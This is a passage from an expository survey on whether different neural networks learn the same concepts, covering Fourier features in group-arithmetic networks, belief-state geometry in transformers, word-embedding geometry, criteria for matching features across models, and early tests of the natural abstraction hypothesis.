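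Large networks can learn the same set of frequencies even though each neuron's frequency is random. If 512 neurons were each assigned one of 56 frequencies independently, the probability that any frequency would be missing is about 0.5%. Two such networks would almost certainly use the same set, though a neuron in one would rarely match the corresponding neuron in the other. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes do learn all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why. Two networks that each learned five frequencies at random would have none in common 61% of the time, so a modest change in design can determine whether networks share all their features or almost none.

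The theory is less complete for groups such as S₅. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which representations a network will learn as an open problem. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how representations emerge when a network with starting weights close to zero is trained on longer products.

### A theorem about invariant networks

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, derived similar waves without analysing training. They considered networks that are invariant to a finite group, meaning that the output stays the same when a member of the group transforms the input. An example is a network that gives the same output however one rotates an image. Their theorem has four main premises:

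- The weights are complex numbers, or matrices of them.
- Transforming the input has the same effect on the output as applying the inverse transformation to the weights.
- If two settings of the weights have the same size and compute the same function, they differ only by a unitary transformation (a generalised rotation) at each neuron.
- Each neuron's weights are rich enough to produce every possible value of its signal. For a neuron with a single complex output, this only means that the weights are not all zero.

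The conclusion is that each neuron's weights form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear transformation.

For a single neuron and a group of n shifts around a circle, shifting the input doesn't change the output, so shifting the weights doesn't either. By the third premise, shifting the weights by one step must then multiply them all by the same complex number u of size 1. After n steps the weights are back where they started, so uⁿ = 1. Therefore u is a rotation by k/n of a full turn for some whole number k, and the weights follow a wave of frequency k.

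The third premise is itself an identifiability assumption. Marchetti and colleagues prove it for several kinds of network, but don't know whether it holds for attention. Ordinary networks also use real weights, and a network that adds numbers is not invariant to a shift in one input, because the shift changes the answer. The theorem therefore makes Fourier waves in the addition networks less surprising, but doesn't prove that they must appear.

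It also leaves k undetermined, which matches the experiments, where networks learned representations from a common family but differed in which members they used. If the weights are also orthonormal, together they contain every irreducible representation, so the set of representations cannot vary between networks.

### Agreement at different levels

Whether these networks count as universal depends on the level of description. Their individual weights differ, and they often choose different representations from the same list. Whether their circuits match depends on which features one compares. For example, Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup of S₅ used either of two representations, depending on the run, so two runs could match in their cosets but differ in their representations. McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm covers every design they tested for modular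 addition, but its extension to other groups remains a conjecture.

Researchers reached these distinctions by combining mathematics with measurement. Representation theory gave them the list of candidates, but they had to study the neurons closely to find reason to doubt the proposed matrix multiplication. A proof then showed how the rival accounts were related, and when attempts to obtain guarantees failed, researchers found networks that neither account fully explained.

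The lower levels still matter when two networks share an abstract algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for inputs certain distances apart, while a clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Someone who knew only that both networks add by combining waves could not have predicted which sums each would get wrong.

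## Shapes predicted from the statistics of the data and then found in networks

Outside group arithmetic, researchers can sometimes use the statistics of the training data to predict how a network will arrange what it learns, and then check trained networks for that arrangement.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Together, the probabilities are called a belief state.

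One of their processes, Mess3, has three states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the update has two steps:

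1. Allow for a possible move. The first state now has probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and each of the others has 0.11375.
2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the state outputs B, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and divide by the total. The new belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Seeing B before A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) instead, so the order of the tokens matters.

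Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Seeing the token A moves every point into a smaller, distorted triangle towards A's corner, and seeing B or C does the same towards B's or C's corner. Each further token repeats this within the smaller triangles. The beliefs that an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, whose shape follows entirely from the probabilities of the process.

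### Why the next prediction is not enough

A network that learns only to predict the next token needs more than that token's probabilities, as another process from the same paper shows. The process repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, and also gives 0 and 1 equal chances. But if the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 for the first observer and 1 for the second.

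A recurrent network carries a single running state from token to token, so merging these two contexts would worsen its later predictions. An earlier theorem implies that the state of an optimal recurrent network must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it is less clear that the same requirement applies, and Shai and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis to test.

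### Looking for the fractal

For every possible context of up to ten tokens, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations a in the transformer's last layer and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b.

The theory determined the fractal and each context's position in it. The regression fitted only the projection of the activations, using 130 parameters for nearly 90,000 contexts. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a typical error of about 0.02. The fit was about as good when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the contexts and tested it on the rest. The fit improved gradually as the network trained. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which context, the regression put every context near the centre of the triangle.

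In Mess3, the next token's probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal alone doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. This counts against the hypothesis that the network arranges contexts only by their next-token probabilities. However, the belief geometry appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer.

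The regression can't show that the network uses the three hidden states as separate concepts. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences, and a linear fit can't distinguish separate concepts from linear combinations of them, as with identifiability up to a linear map.

### How transformers compute beliefs

Bayes' rule builds each belief from the previous one, but attention processes all positions in parallel and adds up contributions from earlier tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers handle this difference on variants of Mess3. Each token's contribution shrank by a constant factor with every step back. The sum of the contributions formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry, and the rest of the layer then transformed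 it into that geometry.

If the process moves to each other state with probability x, the theory multiplies a token's contribution by 1 − 3x for each place back. For x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a token five places back counts for about 5% as much as the current one. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay in trained networks before they derived the full account, but the account also led to a less obvious prediction. When x is greater than one third, the factor is negative, so contributions should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head can't produce this pattern, but two can. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head fixed the problem.

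A recurrent network could apply Bayes' rule directly, so networks of different designs might reach the same geometry by different computations. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on processes whose most compact description needs the mathematics of quantum states or something more general. The networks ran on ordinary computers. Both designs matched the geometry of the most compact description better than that of a classical approximation that remembers a fixed number of tokens. Randomly initialised networks did not show the compact geometry.

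### Separate parts in separate subspaces

*Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), addresses more directly how networks divide up the information they represent. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in a token to show that it had parts.

Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state, and normalisation removes one dimension. A network that tracked all combinations of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. The researchers worked out both geometries in advance. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, whereas tracking all combinations would have needed 135. The processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Recurrent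 networks gave similar but less clear results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the parts separately lost useful information. The transformers still settled near 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with a lot of noise they later used more. This suggests that training favours separate parts even when that makes predictions somewhat less accurate, which gives some support to discreteness. But the separation is between subspaces of about two dimensions, and the experiment doesn't single out any direction within them.

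### Circles from word counts

Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve. Researchers had already found these shapes when *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derived them from counts of how often words occur together.

Their theory concerns word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. For words i and j, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the probability that they occur near each other. Their association is

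Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero if they occur together only as often as chance would predict. Training approximately makes the dot products of the embeddings match this table as closely as their dimension allows.

In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. Write the association at an interval of d months as C(d), and number the months from 0 to 11. For a wave with n cycles a year, let k = 2πn/12. Then

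Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(kj) = λ cos(ki), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(kd).

So multiplying the wave by the table changes its size but not its shape. The same is true of the sine wave, with the same λ. The best embedding therefore gives month i the coordinates √λ cos(ki) and √λ sin(ki), up to a constant, for each n with a positive λ. With n = 1, these coordinates trace a circle. In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes λ largest for the slowest wave, so the circle is the largest component. Faster waves bend it into a saddle. Years don't repeat in a cycle as months do, so similar mathematics gives them an open, rippled curve.

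The sine and cosine have the same λ, so any rotation of the circle fits equally well. Two networks could therefore share the circle of months without sharing any single direction within it.

### What the theory predicted and what researchers fitted

Karkada and colleagues estimated how fast C falls from the Wikipedia counts, not from the embeddings. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves in the embeddings well, but usually got their overall size wrong. It also made two new predictions. Plotting any two components of the year embeddings against each other should give a particular looping curve, and the squared error in reading off the year should fall in inverse proportion to the number of components used. Both held in Wikipedia embeddings, except for kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles.

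The language model Gemma 2 2B has the same circle and curve, but no theorem guarantees this. It also has features the theory doesn't cover. For instance, it processes years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 are similar.

The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed the associations between months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their associations with the months were enough to restore the right order, while those of number words were not. To explain this, the researchers modelled the season as a latent that mediates between words, as a natural latent does. The remaining circle shows that many other words carry the same information about the season. However, a single word carries little of it, so redundancy could hold only for large groups of words.

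Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often chords occur together stays roughly the same when all the chords are transposed or when inversion swaps major and minor. The theory predicts that the chord embeddings form two interleaved circles, which correspond to the circle of fifths. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings. Transposition alone explained the counts about equally well, though with 26 adjustable parameters instead of 19, so the experiment did not rule out that simpler symmetry.

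Their most informative test used stars and constellations, which other researchers had found arranged on a sphere inside language models. If association depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the sphere should be the first in a series of patterns called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues looked for the next patterns in the published activations and found them in the predicted order in five of seven models, so a plain sphere does not fully describe those representations. They had no access to the models' training data, so they checked the dependence on angle in the activations instead.

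They also looked for the pattern in text. Of 24 astronomy books, they kept the four in which the association between objects followed their positions in the sky, and embeddings from these books showed a weaker version of the sphere. In a much larger sample of Wikipedia, association had almost no relation to position, because many of the words mostly had other meanings there. Two learners could therefore read about the same sky and arrange its objects differently, which limits what counts as "the same environment" in a claim of universality.

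### A ring planted in ordinary text

The circle of months shows a correlation between text and network. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested whether changing the text changes the arrangement. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

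A linear readout of the transformer's activations explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the active direction. A linear readout of a control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, explained 41%, so most of the fit did not depend on the ring.

The average activations for the eight directions also formed a ring, but this could have been an artefact, because activations just after a switch still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before each document's first switch. The ring disappeared from the two main components, but a ring in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the correct order did no better than average. This is good evidence that the way a hidden variable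 changes over time can shape how a network arranges that variable's values, though the planted ring was a minor part of the network's activity.

### Information that must be kept and the form it takes

Experiments show that trained networks store beliefs in a form that linear regression can read, but none of the arguments about optimal prediction implies that they must. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits without representing the beliefs linearly. The output layer gives some reason to expect networks to represent the logarithms of the next-token probabilities linearly, but the probabilities themselves, rather than their logarithms, are linear in the beliefs.

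Researchers can also calculate the correct beliefs only when they know the process that generates the data. A hidden Markov process with enough states, possibly infinitely many, can describe any text, but nobody knows that process for English. Beliefs about its hidden state would probably need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet describe how.

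In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without knowing the process that generates the text. He looked for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. If the position within such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also gave clear results when Levinson used it to steer the model's text. It seemed to track grammatical person, but one of its three corners had no clear meaning. This is much weaker evidence than the fractal, because no theory predicted which shapes should be there.

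Curved shapes also complicate counts of shared features. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by an interpretability company, describes a curve in a language model along which words are ordered by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split the curve into more than 20 features, with labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" that did not mention rhyme. As with interchangeable features in a plane, two autoencoders could split the same curve in different places and create a false mismatch.

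## What counts as the same concept in a theorem and in a matching study

Even if two autoencoders split the rhyme curve in different places, the activations of all of one autoencoder's features show roughly where a word lies on the curve, and so can be used to predict the activations of the other's features. Whether the two represent the same concept depends on the criterion. The table compares six criteria, the first three from theorems and the last three from experiments.

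| Criterion | What is compared | Over which inputs | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual determination of latents | One latent from each agent's model, by the uncertainty about each that remains once the other is known | All possible outcomes, weighted by probability, once the agents agree on how to divide the observations | How each agent encodes the latent, and how hard it is to compute |
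| Agreement of groups of latents | A latent together with all latents of wider scope, in each model | The same, with every observation as a separate variable | How each agent divides information within a group, and how hard it is to compute |
| Equality up to a linear map | The two models' whole embeddings | All inputs, given identical predictions | Which directions stand for single concepts |
| Correlation of activations | One unit or feature from each network | A sample of text or images that researchers chose | Scale, curved relations, information spread over several units, and why a unit responds |
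| Neighbour overlap | The k inputs closest to each input | A chosen sample, often about 1,000 items | Exact distances, and which features bring inputs together |
| Same effect when intervened on | The change in each network's output when researchers alter a feature | Chosen prompts, at a chosen strength | What activates the feature, and effects on outputs that nobody measured |

Shi and colleagues call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on the order of all distances between inputs is stronger than agreement on neighbours, because the order determines the neighbours. Some criteria cannot be ranked this way. Two models can share all their neighbours without sharing a minimum spanning tree, or the reverse. Neither determination nor correlation is stronger than the other, as three small examples show.

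### Where determination and correlation disagree

Suppose half of all gears turn fast, and let λ be 1 for a fast gear and 0 for a slow one. Suppose also that half the gears are painted, independently of speed, and let r be 1 for a painted gear and 0 for an unpainted one. Network A has a unit equal to λ. Network B has two units. One equals r, and the other equals r XOR λ, which is 1 when exactly one of r and λ is 1.

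B's units differ when the gear is fast and match when it is slow, so together they determine λ, and H(λ|B) = 0. But the XOR unit is 1 for half of the fast gears (the unpainted ones) and half of the slow gears (the painted ones), so its correlation with λ is zero. The paint unit is also uncorrelated with λ, and so is every weighted sum of the two. A researcher who matched units or fitted a linear map would conclude that B had no concept of speed.

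The opposite can happen too. Suppose each network has a single unit for speed, which is on for half the gears, but the two units disagree about 5% of gears. The correlation between two such units is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of disagreements, so here it is 0.9. Most matching studies would count this as an excellent match. The remaining uncertainty, however, is

H(A|B) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

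out of a total of 1 bit. At a correlation of 0.7, the cut-off that Wang and colleagues used for Pythia and Mamba, the units would disagree about 15% of gears and leave 0.61 bits uncertain. To bring the uncertainty down to 0.01 bits, the correlation would have to be about 0.998.

Rare features cause a different problem because they have little entropy. A feature that is on 1% of the time has only 0.08 bits, since always guessing "off" is right 99% of the time. If a theorem allows an error of 0.1 bits, a system with no information about the feature still meets that bound. Correlation would show that the feature is missing, since nothing in that system would rise and fall with it.

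Many features in sparse autoencoders are rarer still. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a joint dictionary on four small language models and found a feature for the word "free" that was active on 50 of 100,000 tokens, which gives it an entropy of about 0.006 bits. Dividing the remaining uncertainty by the feature's entropy corrects for rarity. The result is 1 for a system that lacks the feature and 0.29 for the two speed units. But the error bound Wentworth and Lorell prove is in absolute bits. To guarantee 90% of the information in the "free" feature, the errors in that bound would have to total less than about 0.0006 bits.

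### Variables in the world and responses on a dataset

The latents in the theorems are variables in an agent's model of the world, defined by how they relate to separate observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* gives an example with 36 points in a plane, drawn from four clusters. The centre of a cluster is a good latent because even one of its points shows roughly where the centre is. One can work this out from how the points are generated, before training any network.

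A feature in a matching study is a list of numbers, one per token. Researchers can correlate two such lists without knowing what either feature represents or dividing the input into X₁ and X₂. Lan and colleagues, for example, state that they do not measure how well the models capture "true features".

The two approaches also treat repeated observations differently. *Research directions in condensation* considers a table of many properties measured on many people, and treats each person's measurements as separate variables, not as repeated draws of the same ones. In a matching study, a million tokens are a million draws of one pair of activations. This difference affects concepts that apply to a whole passage. Suppose two networks both register the topic of a document, but one does so a sentence later than the other. Each network's activations over the document determine the topic, but the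 token-by-token correlation between the two topic features could be low. Such a lag is plausible, since Mamba stores a pair of tokens one position later than a Transformer does.

Matching studies have the practical advantage of not needing an agreed division into X₁ and X₂, a choice that remains disputed in the theory of natural latents. Anyone can run a matching study on two networks, but the result depends on the sample. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues classified 1,397 features of their joint dictionary as specific to one model. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these were still classified that way, while 497 were classified as shared and nearly all the rest were too rare to classify. Changing the source of the text seems to have mattered less. On Wikipedia articles, which they had not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation between models was still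 0.72.

### Determination against ease of extraction

Determination has the advantage of covering every possible encoding. If knowing everything about network B still leaves some uncertainty about A's concept, no method of translation can remove it, so a failure of determination is decisive.

We learn much less from success. If no two inputs give a layer exactly the same activations, which is plausible for a wide layer, the activations determine the input and anything one could compute from it, including every feature of every other network that receives the same input. This also holds for a network with random weights. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that a translation exists, but here one exists trivially, and it may be that nobody can find or run it.

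Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a measure that takes the difficulty into account. Let Z be a network's activations, Y the concept and V a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to state Y from Z, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same without Z. For the network with the XOR unit, the usable information about speed is 0 bits if V contains only linear predictors. It is 1 bit if V also contains a predictor that checks whether the two units differ.

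By this measure, the similarity of two networks depends on the observer. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity can only stay the same or rise as V grows. They also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models by predicting one layer from the other. Unrestricted linear maps with a constant gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with rescaling, and then rotations alone. Centred kernel alignment closely tracked the scores for rotations with rescaling (R² = 0.94), so reporting it in effect means choosing an observer. All the networks were of the same broad type, and none were transformers.

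Almudévar and Ortega also trained maps from a layer of one network into a layer of another, and measured how well the rest of the receiving network then worked. Often the map worked in only one direction. A study that reports a match in one direction may therefore have found only that one network's concept is a function of the other's, which is weaker than finding that the two concepts are the same.

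The argument for using correlation is that people who want to monitor or alter a system need a concept they can locate. They can use a pair of correlated features directly, but not a proof that a translation exists. However, a high correlation may come from the inputs alone. The two units that differ on about 5% of gears might be two noisy detectors of speed. Or one might detect speed and the other temperature, in a dataset where 95% of gears are either fast and hot or slow and cool. The correlation and the remaining uncertainty would be the same in both cases. Only data with enough fast, cold gears would distinguish them.

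More data can't settle every such question. As Landau and Keren point out, a state that responds to a dog also responds to the pattern of light the dog reflects, and no dataset of photographs separates the two.

For concept universality, it would be reasonable to let V contain whatever the network's own next few layers could compute, because the network can't use information it can't extract. This is a middle course between accepting determination by any map, which seems too generous, and requiring correlation between single units, which seems too strict. Under this rule, the network with the XOR unit could have a concept of speed, since a small layer can compare two units. Whether it does have one depends on whether any later layer makes the comparison.

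### What interventions add

Even identical activations don't show that two networks use a concept in the same way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations while computing different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have less of this freedom and must use task-specific representations. Interventions directly test how each network uses the concept.

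Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested features that seemed to start translation in the language model Gemma 2. They found 22 features that were consistently active in all four of their settings, which varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction. They then doubled each feature's activation at the last token of the prompt, or set it to zero, and scored the translations of 862 texts with COMET, a measure of translation quality. The unaltered model scored between 63 and 68.

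Only one of the 22 features had a large effect in the expected directions. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Doubling it also helped in all 23 language combinations tested. The other 21 features had small or inconsistent effects. The number of recurring features in Gemma 3 was also 22, and Nguyen and colleagues again singled out one.

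This is strong evidence that a feature can recur without having the effect its recurrence suggests. But it concerns recurrence across languages within one model, so it doesn't show how many of the features matched between two models would fail the same test. The number that fail also depends on how large an effect the test requires. In Gemma 3, six other features moved the score in the expected directions in all four settings, though usually by less.

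Ognev and colleagues tested 280 features from their joint dictionary, mostly ones that all four models used and whose activations correlated well. They added each feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features, so the same feature tends to have related effects in different models. The overlap understates this similarity, because a feature for geological strata raised English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

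The researchers labelled 90 of the features separately for each of the four models, using the texts that activated them most, and all four labels named the same concept for 88. The features matched much more closely across models in what activates them than in what they do, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. These figures don't describe features in general, because the dictionary's training favoured features that could replace one another across models, and the researchers selected the candidates partly for high correlation.

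Some features that matched on activation had no visible effect on the models' writing. Ognev and colleagues tried steering with 12 features. Features for broad topics, such as religion or nutrition, worked in most of the models. Features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, never worked at any strength. Later layers may still use a month detector's signal that a month has been mentioned, but steering tests only whether the feature makes the model write about months.

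Removing a feature can also fail to show its importance, because the network may have the information elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features in GPT-2 that help the model choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for that feature's name and hardly affected other names. But when the researchers removed 15 together, the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time, down from 100%. Two networks could use the same feature in the same way and still react differently to its removal, if only one also had the information elsewhere.

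The choice of sparse autoencoder also affects the result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared three families of autoencoder on six language models. In the same model, a feature for a given token could be necessary in one family and redundant in another. Researchers who compare interventions across models, like those who compare activations, therefore need a baseline for how much the result changes when they replace only the autoencoder.

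Intervention tests also need a limit on how complex the map from a network to an algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, replace a variable's value with the one from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also found maps that scored 100% on the two-names task for language models with random weights.

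So this test becomes trivial in the same way as determination does. The useful measure is how complex the map has to be. For the two-names task, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which is a better sign that a network has learned an algorithm than the existence of a map alone. A comparison between two networks could likewise report the simplest map that makes interventions in one predict interventions in the other.

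### What a match rate implies for each theorem

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba and reported that 55% of one network's features have a partner in the other with a correlation above 0.7. Such a figure could show that trained networks don't meet a theorem's premises, but it can't refute the proof.

The match rate does not test Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because the researchers have not chosen X₁ and X₂ or checked that any of the features is a natural latent. Every feature could have a match even if none were natural latents. The match rate could also be zero even if each network determined all the other's latents through encodings like the XOR unit.

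The agreement theorem for condensation is also unaffected, because it is about groups of latents. A count of single matches would treat Alice's and Bob's private bits in the word example as failures, although the theorem allows them.

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't imply any particular match rate, because it doesn't establish whether the networks share individual directions. A failed linear fit would be more informative than a low match rate. If two models made almost the same predictions, as measured by the stricter distance that Nielsen and colleagues defined, but no linear map even approximately related their embeddings, the models would have to violate the diversity condition or come so close to violating it that the guarantee was useless.

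Marchetti and colleagues' theorem allows a match rate of zero between two networks that learn group arithmetic, because the networks can use different frequencies from the same list. Neurons that followed no single representation would be evidence against the theorem's premises, but researchers could find them by examining just one network.

A match rate is most relevant to theorems about recovering individual concepts, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues. If two learners meet that theorem's assumptions, every concept that depends on the class must have exactly one partner in the other learner. A match rate well below the rate for repeated extractions from one network would therefore suggest that the data or the learners violate at least one assumption. The theorem allows each concept's scale to be stretched unevenly, which can lower an ordinary correlation, so researchers should correlate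 ranks instead. A high match rate would be only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because networks with the same design and training data could match for other reasons.

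## Attempts to test the abstraction theorems on trained networks

A direct test of natural latents or condensation has to measure mediation, redundancy or retrieval cost in trained networks, which a matching study does not have to do. Wentworth began working towards such tests in April 2021, four years before he and Lorell published their theorem.

### The 2021 plan

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) treated the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He split it into three claims: that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system, that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and that many kinds of learner use approximately the same ones.

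He planned to simulate physical systems in detail and calculate which information about one part helps to predict distant parts. He would then train various models on the same systems and check which summaries they had learned. The results would suggest theorems about which learners form which abstractions, and he would run further experiments on cases the theorems did not cover. The end product would be an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard form. If the hypothesis is true, applying the algorithm to the real world should give recognisable human concepts, such as trees and cars.

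The first obstacle was that a direct calculation has to average over all possible values of the variables between two distant parts, which is infeasible for realistic systems. Wentworth therefore started with an artificial network of linearly related variables with normally distributed noise. Between two distant regions of 110 variables, the shared information had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim about small summaries, but the experiment couldn't test the claim about human concepts because people have no concepts for parts of a random network. The main results Wentworth listed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a project update on his first six months, were theorems.

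### Two small experiments

Wentworth later ran simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one classifier, a few images that the network got wrong or barely got right dominated every effect he measured. He concluded that the phenomenon he was looking for wasn't very relevant.

A second experiment worked better. It used a simple generative model that turns a list of numbers z into an image. A small change δz alters the image by about J δz, where the Jacobian matrix J describes how strongly each pixel responds to each input number. The singular value decomposition of J ranks the directions in which the image can change, from most to least responsive.

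Wentworth took two networks trained on the same data and found inputs for which they produced nearly the same image. The directions in which that image could easily change were roughly the same in both networks. He also found that non-adjacent patches of an image responded strongly to the same few input directions and were otherwise nearly independent. This is a rough, local version of what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

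He called the work "rough heuristic testing" and said it revealed little about the networks' internals. The agreement between the two networks is also weak evidence of shared concepts because the directions he compared were changes in the output. Two networks that learned to produce the same kind of image should agree on which small changes keep it realistic, whatever variables they use inside.

### The 2023 dispute over theory and experiment

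In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that almost two years had passed without a major test of the hypothesis, although testing it was the original reason for developing the theory. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had been optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers accepted that experiments sometimes need theory first. But interpretability researchers were already making progress on universality without this theory, and the reviewers weren't sure that the theory had brought a major test any closer. They also warned against leaving the remaining work to others. Two of Wentworth's theorems had been public for about 18 months before the reviewers became the first to write out full formal versions.

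Wentworth agreed with several of their criticisms, including that his results ignored how a system encodes its abstractions, but he defended running few experiments. He replied that he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that the open details were those "where it's hard to tell whether we're measuring the right thing". An experiment run too early could precisely measure the wrong quantity. He ran experiments when he expected them to help him find the right definitions, not to make his work easier to defend.

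He also doubted that interpretability alone could answer the question. He thought that knowing a network's inputs and how it transforms them doesn't generally tell us what its internal quantities represent. Researchers had worked this out for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors and modular addition, but the approach failed in later layers. The reviewers thought that tracing a computation does let researchers test what a neuron represents. One reviewer agreed that too much concern with precision can lead people to the wrong questions, but thought this was avoidable. He also saw an opposite danger, that people keep thinking about important problems without producing a usable result.

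Later work on group arithmetic gives some support to both the theory-first and experiment-first approaches. Chughtai and colleagues measured real properties of their networks but misidentified the algorithm, which is the kind of mistake Wentworth feared. However, other researchers found the mistake by running more experiments on similar networks, and the original result would not have existed if everyone had waited for a finished theory.

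A more basic obstacle to testing the 2023 theory was that one central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables and implied nothing about finite approximations. Nate Soares pointed this out in his review of Wentworth's work that year, objecting that the theorem could not explain the concept of a window because there are only finitely many windows. The 2025 theorem on natural latents removes this obstacle because it covers two variables and bounds the error in bits.

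It doesn't answer another criticism, which a commenter on the 2023 review raised. A theory that claims all minds learn the same abstractions needs to engage with learning theory, the study of how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. An abstraction could satisfy both conditions for a natural latent and still take more examples to learn than any real system will see.

### A trial of the condensation score

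In 2026 Jan Kirchner calculated condensation scores for features from trained networks. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. A network provides candidate latents but not their scopes, so he first had to decide which tokens each feature is about.

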